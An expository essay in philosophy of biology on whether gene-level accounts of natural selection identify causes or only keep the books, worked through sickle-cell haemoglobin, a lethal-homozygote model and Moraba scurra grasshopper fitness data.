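# Genic selection: bookkeeping or causal claim?

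## The question, and one case of selection described at two levels

Genic selection is natural selection among the variants of a single gene. The American biologist George C. Williams named it in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), a book that persuaded many of his colleagues that selection ultimately acts on the gene rather than the organism or the group. Biologists can describe any episode of evolution by natural selection as a list of genes, each with a fitness and a frequency that changes from one generation to the next. Critics of Williams accept that the list is correct, but they compare it to a ledger because someone who reads only the totals may not learn what caused one gene to gain on another, or may misunderstand the cause.

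Biologists and philosophers have argued over this since about 1980, as part of a wider controversy over the "units of selection". The central question applies to more than genes. If someone correctly describes a process in terms of its smallest parts, has she identified what drove it, or only recorded how it turned out? The description could be correct either way, so the answer has to depend on something else.

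### Alleles, fitness, and selection for a property

A gene sits at a fixed place on a chromosome, its locus. Geneticists call the variants that can occupy a locus alleles. Most animals carry their chromosomes in pairs, so an individual has two alleles at a locus, one from each parent, and the two together make up its genotype there. Two alleles, say A and S, give three genotypes: the homozygotes AA and SS, and the heterozygote AS. A sperm or egg carries one allele of the pair, and each allele normally gets into half of them. (Meiotic drive, in which one allele gets into more than half, is a different kind of case.)

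An organism's fitness is its expected number of offspring, which can differ from the number it actually leaves. In *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, Elliott Sober (2006) first defines it as the probability that the organism grows from egg to adult multiplied by the expected number of offspring of the adult, then qualifies this for cases in which offspring numbers fluctuate at random. An animal with a one-half chance of no offspring, a one-quarter chance of one, and a one-eighth chance each of two and three has an expected number of 0.875, although no animal can leave a fraction of an offspring. Sober adds that evolutionary theorists have little use for the fitness of single organisms. They assign fitness to traits, and a trait's fitness is the average fitness of the individuals that have it.

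Genotype fitness, the expected survival or reproduction of organisms with a given genotype, is also an average. It is taken over individuals that differ in their other genes, in diet and in where they live. Averages therefore occur at every level of description, and containing them does not by itself make a gene-level account mere bookkeeping.

A trait can also spread without helping its bearers reproduce. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, Sober (2010) imagines a population in which some organisms have hearts, which pump blood and make a thumping noise, while the rest have neither the pump nor the noise. Some generations later, all of them have hearts. Pumping and thumping have increased by the same amount, so there has been selection of both. But there was selection only for pumping, because on Sober's definition there is selection for a trait in a population if and only if having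 the trait causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population.

In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini deny that there can be selection for one of two perfectly correlated traits and not for the other. Sober answers that "selection for" is an ordinary causal notion that experiments can test. An experimenter could muffle hearts while letting them pump, or stop the pumping while keeping the noise, and see which organisms survive. Geneticists face the same problem with genes that lie close together on a chromosome. A neutral or harmful gene can become more frequent because its neighbour is advantageous, which geneticists call genetic hitchhiking. A rise in an allele's frequency alone is therefore evidence only of selection of that allele, not of selection for it. Researchers can find out which gene makes the difference by disabling one, then the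 other, then both.

Two more terms name different roles in the process. A replicator passes on its structure through copies of itself. An interactor interacts as a whole with its environment, and its success or failure makes some replicators leave more copies than others. In a herd where faster deer escape predators more often, the deer are interactors and the genes that make them faster are replicators. Richard Dawkins, the biologist who coined "replicator", called organisms like the deer "vehicles"; the philosopher David Hull proposed "interactor" in 1980.

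The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) lists four questions that have been asked about units of selection: which things are interactors, which are replicators, who benefits in the long run, and at what level adaptations appear. Dawkins cared most about long-run benefit, and he could answer that surviving alleles are the beneficiaries while agreeing that selection acts most directly on vehicles. The charge of bookkeeping concerns interactors, so showing that genes are the replicators or the ultimate beneficiaries does not by itself answer it.

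### From Williams's averages to the charge of bookkeeping

Williams argued partly from permanence. Small advantages can add up to an adaptation only if the things that have them last for many generations, and bodies do not. In the excerpts in Sober's anthology, he remarks that Socrates may have left plenty of children, but the hemlock destroyed his phenotype, meaning the body and behaviour that develop from a genotype in an environment. His genotype was lost too, because sexual reproduction breaks up every genotype and recombines the pieces, but his genes may still exist. Williams therefore defined a gene as any hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information itself changes. He put mutation rates between one in ten thousand and one in ten billion per generation, and noted that selection in nature often runs at ten times the rate of mutation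 or far more.

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Units of Selection and the Structure of the Multi-Level Genome*, reported that most evolutionary biologists of the time took the gene to be the only unit of selection, and he dated the rise of this view to Williams's book. The permanence of genes is a good reason to record long-run evolutionary change in terms of genes. It matters less for identifying causes, because a deer may live only a few years and still be what wolves catch or fail to catch.

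Williams also made a claim about averages, and most of the later argument goes back to it. He held that substituting one allele for another always has some arithmetic mean effect on fitness in a given population, however much the gene's effects depend on other genes and on surroundings. If the mean is positive, the allele spreads. He wrote that selection acts on genes only indirectly, through phenotypes, and that a favoured gene must raise reproductive success as the "arithmetic mean effect of its activity in the population".

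Dawkins, who brought this view to a wide public in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), compared genes to oarsmen. A rowing coach has several candidates for each seat in the boat. He puts together crews at random, races them, shuffles the men and races them again. After some weeks he picks the men who keep turning up in winning boats. A good oarsman sometimes loses because of weak crewmates or an adverse wind, but over many races he wins more often than his rivals for the seat. The boat corresponds to an organism, rivals for a seat to alleles at a locus, and the shuffling to sexual reproduction.

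In a variant of the story, some of the oarsmen speak only English and some only German, and crews that share a language row better. The coach doesn't know this and keeps crediting individuals for wins. He still ends up with a crew that speaks one language, and which one depends on which was more common in the pool at the start. Dawkins concluded that selection among individuals is enough to produce a well-matched team.

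Suppose that in this variant each boat holds two men, and that a same-language pair wins 60 per cent of its races and a mixed pair 40 per cent. If 70 per cent of the pool speak English, an English speaker can expect to win 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent of his races, and a German speaker 46 per cent. If only 30 per cent speak English, the two figures are reversed. In both pools, the coach's scores are correct and correctly predict whom he will pick. But they don't measure how well anyone rows, since all the men row equally well. A pair's chance of winning depends on whether the two men speak the same language, which a score given to one man doesn't separately record.

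This is roughly the complaint critics make about gene-level accounts. The biologist David Queller, who defends such accounts, sets out the critics' reasoning fairly in *The gene's eye view, the Gouldian knot, Fisherian swords*. They argue that selection acts on phenotypes, not directly on genes, and that phenotypes come from very complicated interactions among genes and environments. The effect of any one gene therefore varies with its context and sometimes reverses, so tracking gene frequencies is bookkeeping that records the effects of selection without identifying its causes. The earliest work Queller cites for the bookkeeping charge is a 1980 paper by Wimsatt, followed by the 1982 article in which Sober and the geneticist Richard Lewontin developed it at length.

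The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg accused Sober and Lewontin of confusing a causal theory with a mathematical model. In *Reply to Rosenberg on Genic Selectionism*, they answered that Williams and Dawkins had made that mistake by taking the "computational adequacy" of a model for a substantive theory of causes. Being able to represent evolution with a selection coefficient for each gene does not show what selection acts on.

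Williams held other biologists to a similar standard, asking them to examine the causal mechanism, and not just a beneficial statistical effect, before crediting a group with an adaptation. Earthworms, for example, improve the soil as they feed, which benefits later earthworms. But he refused to call their feeding a mechanism for improving soil, because the worm's gut can be fully explained as a device for nourishing the worm. His critics ask for the same examination of mechanism before anyone attributes an average to a single allele.

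### One locus, two alleles

The simplest model in population genetics is enough to illustrate the question. It describes a large population with two alleles at one locus, A and a, at frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. Individuals mate at random with respect to this locus, and the genotypes differ only in their chance of surviving to breed. The fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa are w1, w2 and w3.

A newborn has genotype AA if it inherits an A from each parent, which happens with probability p × p. It can be Aa in two ways, each with probability pq. The genotypes AA, Aa and aa therefore make up p², 2pq and q² of the newborns. Survival multiplies each share by the genotype's fitness, leaving p²·w1, 2pq·w2 and q²·w3. Their sum is the population's mean fitness, W̄.

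To find the frequency of A among the survivors, count all the alleles in the AA individuals and half of those in the Aa individuals:

p′ = (p²·w1 + pq·w2) / W̄

Every term here refers to a genotype. But both terms in the numerator contain a factor p, and taking it out gives

p′ = p·(p·w1 + q·w2) / W̄ = p·W_A / W̄

where W_A = p·w1 + q·w2. This is the marginal fitness of A, one number that averages the fitnesses of the genotypes in which A occurs according to how often it occurs in each. It has a plain meaning. Pick a copy of A at random among the newborns: with probability p its partner is another A, and with probability q an a. So W_A is the proportion of A copies that survive. By the same reasoning W_a = p·w2 + q·w3, and the mean fitness turns out to be W̄ = p·W_A + q·W_a. Substituting,

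p′ = p·W_A / (p·W_A + q·W_a)

No genotype fitness appears in this formula. A biologist who knew only the allele frequencies and the two marginal fitnesses could predict the allele frequencies in the next generation exactly. Both sides grant that the genic description is computationally adequate in this sense. But the marginal fitnesses depend on p and q, so to predict the generation after next, she needs either new measurements of W_A and W_a or the genotype fitnesses to calculate them.

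The change in one generation is p′ − p = pq·(W_A − W_a) / W̄, so the frequencies stop moving when the two marginal fitnesses are equal. Setting them equal and solving for q gives

q̂ = (w2 − w1) / [(w2 − w1) + (w2 − w3)]

If the heterozygote is fitter than either homozygote (heterozygote superiority), both differences are positive and q̂ lies between 0 and 1. When the frequency of a is below q̂, a is the fitter allele and increases; above q̂, it is less fit and declines, so the population keeps both alleles.

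The formula for the change is a special case of the Price equation, which sets evolutionary change by selection equal to the covariance between a trait and fitness, divided by mean fitness. Queller bases his defence of the gene's-eye view on that equation, and he states explicitly that it is statistical and has no causal content of its own. It supports causal claims only when someone adds a causal model of fitness.

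### Sickle-cell haemoglobin

The standard example of heterozygote superiority is the sickle-cell allele, S, a variant of a gene for haemoglobin. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which kills most of them young if untreated. People with one copy are usually healthy and resist severe malaria better than people with none. Where malaria is common, people with one copy (genotype AS) therefore have the best chance of survival.

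Let the fitnesses be 0.9 for AA, 1 for AS and 0.2 for SS. These values are chosen for easy arithmetic. The equilibrium frequency of S is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.111. The marginal fitnesses depend on where the population starts:

| Frequency of S among newborns | Marginal fitness of S | Marginal fitness of A | Frequency of S among survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.992 | 0.901 | 0.011 |
| 0.111 | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.111 |
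| 0.30 | 0.760 | 0.930 | 0.259 |

The row for an S frequency of 0.3 shows how the two levels fit together. At that frequency, a cohort of 10,000 newborns contains 4,900 AA, 4,200 AS and 900 SS, of whom 4,410, 4,200 and 180 survive. The 8,790 survivors carry 17,580 alleles at the locus, and 4,560 of them, or 25.9 per cent, are S. Counting alleles from the start, regardless of who carries them, gives 6,000 copies of S among the newborns, of which 4,560 (76 per cent) survive, and 14,000 copies of A, of which 13,020 (93 per cent) survive. Both counts cover the same deaths, so they must give the same outcome.

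When S is rare, nearly every copy is paired with an A in a person who resists malaria, and almost all the copies survive. As S becomes more common, more of its copies are paired with another S in a person with sickle-cell disease. At an S frequency of 0.111, the two alleles have the same marginal (average) fitness, so an allele-level table that gives only these averages shows no difference in fitness. Sober and Lewontin concluded that such averages are artifacts.

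Measured fitnesses are of the same order as the invented ones. Walter Bodmer and Luca Cavalli-Sforza, in *Genetics, Evolution, and Man* (1976), used a sample of 12,387 Nigerian adults, of whom 9,365 were AA, 2,993 AS and 29 SS. The frequency of S is 0.123, and at that frequency random mating would produce about 9,527 AA, 2,672 AS and 187 SS. Dividing the observed numbers by the expected ones, and scaling so that AS is 1, gives fitnesses of 0.88, 1 and 0.14. The SS fitness is rough because it is based on 29 people.

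From these estimates the model predicts an equilibrium frequency of 0.12 / 0.98, or 0.122, almost exactly the frequency in the sample. This agreement does not confirm the model, because the method assumes that the population is already at equilibrium. It uses the frequency of S among adults to work out how many newborns of each genotype there must have been, which is legitimate only if selection has left that frequency unchanged. The calculation therefore has to return the frequency that went into it. The causal claim needs independent evidence about malaria and about how people with each genotype fare when they catch it.

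### Marginal and contextual allele fitness

"The fitness of S" can mean two things, which participants in the dispute have often conflated. One is marginal allele fitness, the single average in the table above. The other is contextual allele fitness, a separate figure for the allele with each kind of partner. S has a contextual fitness of 1 when paired with A and 0.2 when paired with another S, while A has 0.9 when paired with another A and 1 when paired with S.

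The contextual figures stay the same as the population evolves, but the marginal fitness of S drops from 0.992 to 0.76 as the allele's frequency rises from 0.01 to 0.3. One or two copies of S still have the same effects on a body, so the drop comes only from a change in the mix of alleles it is paired with.

Marginal fitnesses also leave out information that matters for prediction. A second population might also have S at a frequency of 0.3, but with genotype fitnesses of 0.981 for AA, 0.811 for AS and 0.641 for SS, so that each copy of S lowers its bearer's fitness by 0.17. As in the sickle-cell case, the marginal fitnesses would be 0.76 for S and 0.93 for A, and S would fall to 0.259 in one generation. But the marginal fitness of S would then be 0.793 in the malarial population and 0.767 in the other, and S would eventually settle at 0.111 in the first and disappear from the second. A biologist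 could tell the two populations apart from their contextual fitnesses, but not from a single generation's marginal fitnesses.

Queller's notation shows the difference. It starts from a baseline fitness and adds one term for the effect of the focal allele, one for the effect of its partner, and a joint term for any effect that occurs only when both are present. In the illustrative sickle-cell values, the baseline is AA at 0.9, each S adds 0.1, and the joint term is −0.9, which brings SS down to 0.2. In the second population, the two separate terms are −0.17 each and the joint term is zero. When the joint term is zero, S has the same effect whatever its partner, so a defender of genic selection can state that effect without mentioning the partner. In the sickle-cell case, where the joint term is large, replacing an A with an S raises survival from 0.9 to 1 if the partner is A but lowers it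 from 1 to 0.2 if the partner is S.

Queller also gives a general argument that genes count as causes of selection. Changing an allele in a parent may change both the parent's fitness and its offspring's alleles, whereas changing the parent's phenotype directly can change only its fitness. The gene is thus a common cause of parental fitness and offspring alleles, and selection consists in the association between them. So, in his view, genes are interactors as well as replicators. As he says, this claim is modest, because it requires only that differences in a gene can make differences to fitness. Sober and Lewontin could grant that much for S, but they would still ask whether the allele makes its difference alone or as half of a pair.

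Contextual fitnesses alone do not settle questions of cause either. Suppose that every chromosome with S, and no other, also carries a neutral variant M at a neighbouring locus, so close that reproduction never separates the two. M then has the same marginal fitness as S when rare, 0.992, and the same contextual fitnesses, 1 beside a chromosome without M and 0.2 beside another M. Yet removing M and leaving S in place would not change anyone's survival. There is selection of M but no selection for it, and fitnesses, averaged or not, cannot show this without some knowledge of what the two variants do.

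It is also doubtful whether the contextual figures belong to the gene level at all. "S beside A: 1" and "A beside S: 1" both restate the fitness of the genotype AS, but assign it to one allele instead of the pair. Someone who thinks the genotype is the real cause will say that using these figures concedes the point. A defender of the gene's-eye view will answer that the partner allele is part of the environment in which S acts, as malaria is, though the arithmetic is the same on either reading.

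### Monists and pluralists

In *Bookkeeping or metaphysics*, D. M. Walsh argues that the dispute rests on a false premise. He thinks people argue over units of selection because they take explanations by natural selection to cite causes of survival and reproduction, when these explanations actually cite the statistical structure of a population. That makes the whole theory a "fancy kind of 'bookkeeping'". If he is right, a genotype fitness of 0.2 is as much bookkeeping as a marginal fitness of 0.76. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who describes selection statistically still has to choose which classes of things to track the fitness of, that some choices predict badly, and that any choice already takes a side on which things are the interactors. The objection is sound about prediction, but Walsh could accept it and still deny that the classes that predict best are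 causes. Given the case of M, that denial is not unreasonable. But the same case counts against his larger claim, because experiments do separate S from M, and a biologist who has run them knows something about the process that isn't in the fitness table.

Among those who think that selection has causes to find, monists hold that each selection process has one causally correct level of description, and pluralists hold that several levels can be equally correct. Sober uses the word "pluralistic" differently, applying it to the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who holds that selection occurs among genes in some cases, among organisms in others, and among groups in others. Wilson can still be a monist in the sense above, since each of those processes may have a single correct level.

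There are three positions. The strongest form of the view that grew out of Williams and Dawkins is monist and holds that all selection is genic, including selection in sickle-cell disease. Sober and Lewontin are also monists, but they hold that each selection process has its own level, which for sickle-cell haemoglobin is the genotype. Pluralists hold that we can describe the causes of the same deaths equally well in terms of the S allele and the alleles it is paired with, or in terms of the genotypes AA, AS and SS.

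## Does averaging hide selection? Sober and Lewontin's charge

Sober and Lewontin (1982), in *Artifact, Cause and Genic Selection*, grant that gene-level models predict gene frequencies correctly, but they dispute what this shows about causes. They were answering biologists who argued from parsimony that, because selection coefficients for single genes can represent all evolution by natural selection, it is simplest to think that all selection is for or against single genes. (A selection coefficient is the amount by which a fitness falls short of a chosen standard. If the best genotype has a fitness of 1, a genotype with a fitness of 0.9 has a coefficient of 0.1.) Sober and Lewontin accepted that genic selection sometimes happens, as with the t-allele of the house mouse, a case of meiotic drive. But they denied that being able to represent all evolution by natural selection with single-gene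 coefficients shows that genic selection causes all of it.

Sober and Lewontin give several arguments of differing strength. Most of them count against marginal allele fitness, which is a single average for each allele, but not against contextual fitness, which is a separate value for an allele with each kind of partner.

### A population in which half of every generation dies

In their most extreme example, both homozygotes die before breeding, so the fitnesses of AA, Aa and aa are 0, 1 and 0. Whatever mixture the population starts with, every survivor is Aa, so each allele has a frequency of one half. When the survivors mate, their offspring are 1/4 AA, 1/2 Aa and 1/4 aa. The homozygotes then die, leaving only Aa, and the cycle repeats every generation.

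The marginal fitness of A is p·w1 + q·w2 = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and that of a is also 0.5. Sober and Lewontin state both fitnesses as 1, which differs only in scale, since dividing 0.5 by the population's mean fitness, also 0.5, gives 1. Either way, the alleles are equally fit and their selection coefficients are zero. Someone who reads a zero coefficient as "no selection" would have to say that no selection occurs in a population where half the newborns die because of their genotype.

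Rosenberg (1983), in *Coefficients, effects, and genic selection*, argued that because allele and genotype ratios are the same from one generation to the next, it is equally reasonable to deny that any selection is taking place. He knew that genotype proportions change within each generation, but thought this was arguably not selection at all. López Beltrán (1987), in *Heritability and The Units of Selection*, a Cambridge dissertation defending genic selectionism, quotes the passage and corrects it, saying it would be more adequate to say that there is no evolution.

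The correction is right, as we can see by disturbing the two populations. Suppose that migrants raise the frequency of A among the newborns to 0.6 in each population. If both homozygotes die, the frequency is back at 0.5 among that generation's survivors. If all genotypes survive equally well, it stays at 0.6. The populations had the same allele frequencies before the migrants arrived, but only in the first were differences in survival keeping the frequency of A at 0.5.

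López Beltrán also explains equilibrium in terms of heritability. Selection changes a population only if the favoured trait is heritable, and he holds that at equilibrium this heritability has, in a sense, gone. That fits the lethal example, where all the parents are heterozygotes and there is no variation among them to inherit, but it fits the sickle-cell example less well. When S is at its equilibrium frequency of 0.111 and the other parent is a random member of the breeding population, a child with one AS parent has a 0.5 chance of being AS, while a child with one AA parent has a chance of only 0.111. Heterozygotes are therefore more likely than AA parents to have heterozygous children, and they also survive better. Clegg and colleagues make the general point that, with heterozygote advantage, heterozygosity can be heritable and under selection while allele frequencies stay constant.

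The equilibrium argument refutes the inference from equal average fitnesses to the absence of selection, but it does not affect contextual fitnesses. In the lethal example, A has a fitness of 0 when paired with another A and 1 when paired with a, and this difference is the same at equilibrium as at any other allele frequency. A gene-level account that keeps these contextual fitnesses therefore still captures the difference in survival.

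### Do the two models ever predict differently?

In 2006, Robert Brandon and Frederik Nijhout argued that the genic model makes a false prediction in the equilibrium case, which would refute it empirically. Sober and Lewontin had not claimed that much. The argument concerns genetic drift, the random change in allele frequencies in any finite population because chance affects who breeds.

Take a population of effective size N in which both homozygotes have fitness 1 − s and the heterozygote has 1. Brandon and Nijhout counted selection as dominant when 4Ns is at least 10, and drift as dominant when it is at most 0.1. They then applied the same limits to the genic coefficient, s*, which measures how far the fitness of A falls below that of a:

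s* = s·(2p − 1) / (1 + ps − s)

At p = 0.5, s* and 4Ns* are both zero. They concluded that the genic selectionist must expect drift to dominate the next generation, whereas the genotypic model correctly predicts that selection will hold the population near equilibrium.

*Is there an Empirical Disagreement between Genic and Genotypic Selection Models?* (2014) replies that the limits have to change when the coefficient does. A gap of one kilometre per hour between two runners is a gap of 0.62 miles per hour. Someone who writes "one mile per hour" instead has changed the standard without finding a disagreement about the runners. For example, with N = 200, s = 0.1 and p = 0.55, 4Ns is 80 but 4Ns* is only 8.4. If left unchanged, Brandon and Nijhout's limits would put the same population in two different classes, even though s* was calculated from s and implies the same next generation.

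At exactly p = 0.5 the converted limits give no classification. The 2014 paper concedes this and treats it as another sign that the genic model contains less information, since a model that gives no classification has not made a false prediction. A simpler answer to Brandon and Nijhout is that a genic model does predict a return to equilibrium if it includes the way marginal fitness changes with frequency. If chance raises S from 0.111 to 0.2 in the malarial population, the marginal fitnesses become 0.84 for S and 0.92 for A, and selection brings S down to 0.186 in one generation. The model would predict that S stays at 0.2 only if it kept the zero fitness difference found at equilibrium and left out the rule that produced it. Sober and Lewontin were right to concede that the genic model can predict correctly, provided that it includes that rule.

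### Allele fitnesses that move when nothing else does

If the lethal population starts with A at a frequency of 0.9, nine-tenths of the copies of A are paired with another A and die, so the marginal fitness of A is 0.1 and that of a is 0.9. One generation later both marginal fitnesses are 0.5, although the genotype fitnesses were 0, 1 and 0 throughout.

Sober and Lewontin took this as a sign that the genic coefficients are effects. They called these coefficients "gerrymandered hodgepodges" because geneticists define them from both genotypic coefficients and gene frequencies. The genic coefficients therefore change with the frequencies even while the genotypic coefficients stay constant.

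Instability alone is weak evidence of this. If birds learn to hunt for whichever colour of moth is most common, a moth's chance of survival depends on how common its colour is, but its colour is still a partial cause of its death. Telling such genuine frequency dependence from the spurious kind is a separate problem. The lethal example gives a better reason for suspicion because, as with S in the sickle-cell table, only the mix of partners changed, not what the allele does to a body.

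Rosenberg objected to the contrast between the two levels. He wrote that selection coefficients, whether genic or genotypic, do not cause fitness or selection; "they are effects of fitness differences". He also charged Sober and Lewontin with confusing a causal theory with a mathematical model. They replied that he had "matters precisely backwards".

Rosenberg is right that the coefficients themselves are not causes. People with sickle-cell disease die from abnormal haemoglobin, not from the figure 0.2. López Beltrán cites Jonathan Hodge's comparison with life expectancy, which summarises a person's prospects without being one of the things that affect them. So Sober and Lewontin cannot quite rest their case on the claim that "genic coefficients are effects, genotypic coefficients are causes". But they can restate their point as a contrast that Rosenberg's objection does not undermine. Having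 two S alleles is a bodily condition that leads to the disease, and the genotypic coefficient measures the outcome of that condition. The marginal fitness of S combines the outcomes of two different conditions, one of which protects against malaria.

López Beltrán defends the averages themselves. When A is at 0.9, he would say, it is ludicrous to deny that the rarer allele is a positive causal factor in its own increase just because its advantage will disappear as it spreads. In a historical explanation, contexts should count in proportion to how often they occur. This fairly describes what a marginal fitness is good for. It explains why allele a increases in this generation: nearly all its copies are in heterozygotes. It cannot explain why one newborn lives and another dies, because that depends on both alleles. And since the contextual fitnesses in the lethal example never change, the argument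 from shifting coefficients, like the one from equilibrium, counts only against averages.

### What can and cannot be recovered from an average

Anyone who knows the genotype fitnesses and the allele frequencies can calculate the marginal fitnesses. The reverse calculation is generally impossible because there are more genotype fitnesses than marginal fitnesses. With two alleles there are three genotype fitnesses and two marginal fitnesses. With three alleles there are six and three, and the gap widens as alleles are added. Sober and Lewontin took this asymmetry as evidence that the genotypic description is the basic one.

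They admit an exception in a footnote. If there are only two alleles, and the heterozygote's fitness is set at 1, the reverse derivation works. The sickle-cell numbers illustrate it. With S at 0.3, the marginal fitnesses are 0.76 for S and 0.93 for A. Since the fitness of AS is 1,

0.76 = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × w_SS, so w_SS = 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2

0.93 = 0.7 × w_AA + 0.3 × 1, so w_AA = 0.63 / 0.7 = 0.9

These are the values the averages came from. So, as a purely mathematical matter, the asymmetry fails in the kind of case Sober and Lewontin relied on most.

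The exception is smaller than it looks. Geneticists may set any one genotype's fitness at 1, because multiplying all the fitnesses by the same number does not alter the next generation's frequencies. But the marginal fitnesses have to be on the same scale. In the second population, S is simply harmful, and AA, AS and SS survive at rates of 0.981, 0.811 and 0.641. When S is at 0.3, the marginal fitnesses of S and A are also 0.76 and 0.93. A biologist who set the heterozygote's fitness at 1 but left these marginal figures unchanged would calculate 0.9 for AA and 0.2 for SS, and would wrongly conclude that heterozygotes have an advantage. To rescale properly, she must first know that 81.1 per cent of heterozygotes survive, a fact about a genotype that the averages don't contain.

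She could learn more by waiting a generation. In the malarial population, the marginal fitness of S is 0.760 when its frequency is 0.3, and 0.793 a generation later, when its frequency is 0.259. If the genotype fitnesses are constant, the marginal fitness of S is a linear function of its frequency, so these two points are enough to calculate the fitnesses of AS (1) and SS (0.2). Information lost in one generation's averages can therefore be recovered from the averages of two or more generations.

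It comes back only on the assumption that genotype fitnesses are constant. According to the 2014 paper, Carter Denniston and James Crow showed that many different genotypic fitness functions give the same genic function, and Naoyuki Takahata and Masatoshi Nei discussed an allelic fitness function that could come from heterozygote superiority or from genotype fitnesses that vary with frequency. It is easy to construct a case from the sickle-cell numbers. Imagine a third population in which each copy of S changes its bearer's survival by 0.1 − 0.9q, where q is the frequency of S, and in which the heterozygote's survival is 1 − 0.9q + 0.9q². Starting with S at 0.3, it develops like this:

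| Frequency of S | AA, AS, SS in the malarial population | AA, AS, SS in the third population | Marginal fitness of S in both | Marginal fitness of A in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 0.981, 0.811, 0.641 | 0.760 | 0.930 |
| 0.20 | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 0.936, 0.856, 0.776 | 0.840 | 0.920 |
| 0.111 | 0.9, 1, 0.2 | 0.911, 0.911, 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.911 |

The two populations have the same allele frequencies and the same marginal fitnesses in every generation from here on. In the third population, the heterozygote's fitness is always halfway between those of the homozygotes, so there is never heterozygote superiority. When the frequency of S reaches 0.111, about 9 per cent of newborns die in each population. In the malarial population, the deaths are among AA newborns, from malaria, and SS newborns, from sickle-cell disease, while all the heterozygotes live. In the third population,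 genotype no longer affects survival.

This is the strongest version of the lost-information argument. The alleles have equal marginal fitnesses both at the malarial equilibrium, where selection among genotypes is strong, and in the third population, where there is none. No amount of marginal data can distinguish the two populations, but a biologist who genotyped newborns and adults would see the difference at once. According to the 2014 paper, a genic selectionist can still call the missing information explanatorily irrelevant, but this reply is less and less plausible. Comparing these two populations makes that judgment hard to dispute.

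Contextual fitnesses in the malarial population differ from those in the third population, as they did from those in the second. A defender of genic selection who uses them avoids the argument completely, but has to record as many different fitnesses as the genotypic description does.

### The grasshopper *Moraba scurra*

So far the genotype at one locus has been stable and the allele unstable. Sober and Lewontin's example from nature raises the same difficulty one level up. The Australian grasshopper *Moraba scurra* has two pairs of chromosomes, CD and EF, that each come in two forms. The forms differ by an inversion, a stretch of chromosome turned end to end. Genes inside an inversion rarely recombine with those on the standard form, so each form passes from parent to offspring much like a single allele. CD is either Standard (ST) or Blundell (BL), and EF is either Standard (ST) or Tidbinbilla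 (TD).

Lewontin and the geneticist Michael White estimated how well grasshoppers with each of the nine combinations survive, relative to those with one Blundell and no Tidbinbilla:

| | CD: ST/ST | CD: ST/BL | CD: BL/BL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF: ST/ST | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.834 |
| EF: ST/TD | 0.670 | 1.006 | 0.901 |
| EF: TD/TD | 0.657 | 0.657 | 1.067 |

In grasshoppers with two Standard CD chromosomes, survival falls from 0.791 to 0.670 to 0.657 as the number of Tidbinbilla EF chromosomes goes from zero to one to two. In grasshoppers with two Blundell CD chromosomes, it rises from 0.834 to 0.901 to 1.067. Having two Tidbinbilla chromosomes (TD/TD) is therefore the worst EF genotype on the Standard background and the best on the Blundell background.

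In his 1974 book, Lewontin had stated that two loci can be treated separately only if their effects on fitness multiply. If TD/TD reduced survival by the same factor on every CD background, averaging over the backgrounds would be harmless, because it would give that factor whatever their mix. In the table, however, replacing ST/ST with TD/TD multiplies survival by 0.83 when both CD chromosomes are Standard, by 0.66 when one is Blundell, and by 1.28 when both are Blundell.

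The fitness of an EF genotype therefore depends on the frequency of Blundell. If the two chromosome pairs combine at random and Blundell has a frequency of 0.2, the average fitnesses of ST/ST, ST/TD and TD/TD are 0.860, 0.787 and 0.673, and selection works against Tidbinbilla. If Blundell has a frequency of 0.9, they are 0.863, 0.918 and 0.989, and selection favors Tidbinbilla. These genotype fitnesses vary with frequency, as the marginal fitness of S does. Sober and Lewontin themselves called such one-locus values "artifacts" of the fitnesses of the larger combinations.

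But if context can make a one-locus genotype an artifact, it is unclear which genotypes would not be artifacts. The nine grasshopper figures are averages too, as all genotype fitnesses are. Even the sickle-cell genotypes have constant fitnesses only where malaria is constant. Without malaria, AS people lose their survival advantage over AA people. López Beltrán concludes that every fitness, at any level, depends on its surroundings, and that being stable across a wider range of them makes only a "pragmatic" difference.

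He is right that no level is stable without limit. But when selection at the haemoglobin locus changes the frequency of S, the marginal fitnesses change and the genotype fitnesses stay the same. A description that stays constant as selection proceeds is better for predicting many generations ahead. That matters in practice, but constancy doesn't make something a cause. In the second population, the genotype fitnesses are also constant, yet each S has an effect of its own, the same whatever its partner.

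Sober and Lewontin's test for harmful averaging resembles an argument that Sober later developed with David Sloan Wilson about averaging the fitnesses of individuals across groups. Okasha (2004), in *The “averaging fallacy” and the levels of selection*, compared the two and found them incompatible if taken at face value. Anyone who accepts Sober and Lewontin's criterion for alleles has to reject Sober and Wilson's for individuals, and vice versa. He suggested that they might be reconciled if "genic selection" is ambiguous. At the least, calling a calculation "averaging" is not enough to show that it is mistaken.

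Contextual fitness is harder to apply to the grasshoppers than to sickle-cell disease. Giving Tidbinbilla one fitness when paired with Standard and another when paired with Tidbinbilla still averages over the CD chromosomes, so the contexts must include those as well. No information is then lost, but the longer list shows the reversal, with Tidbinbilla harmful in some contexts and helpful in others. The question behind the uniform-effect condition is whether something with opposite effects in different contexts can count as a cause in the population, and using contextual fitnesses does not avoid that question.

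### Grue, a resultant force, and an argument that proves too much

Sober and Lewontin also compared the genic coefficients with two examples from outside biology. One is the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented term "grue". In one version, a thing is grue if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. An emerald that stays green is grue until that date but not afterwards, although the stone has not changed. Similarly, the marginal fitness of A in the lethal example went from 0.1 to 0.5 while the effect of every genotype stayed the same. Both descriptions are true, and both combine ordinary properties using something external, a date for grue and a frequency for marginal fitness.

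Goodman's example also creates a problem for anyone who uses it this way. Let "bleen" mean blue before the date or green after it. A speaker who started with "grue" and "bleen" could define green as grue before the date and bleen after it, and would think that our word was the artificial one. Being definable from other terms therefore does not prove that a term is artificial. In the footnote's two-allele case, too, each set of fitnesses can be derived from the other. We need to know what the haemoglobin does to say which set describes the cause, and Sober and Lewontin's case is stronger where it draws on that than where it relies on definitions.

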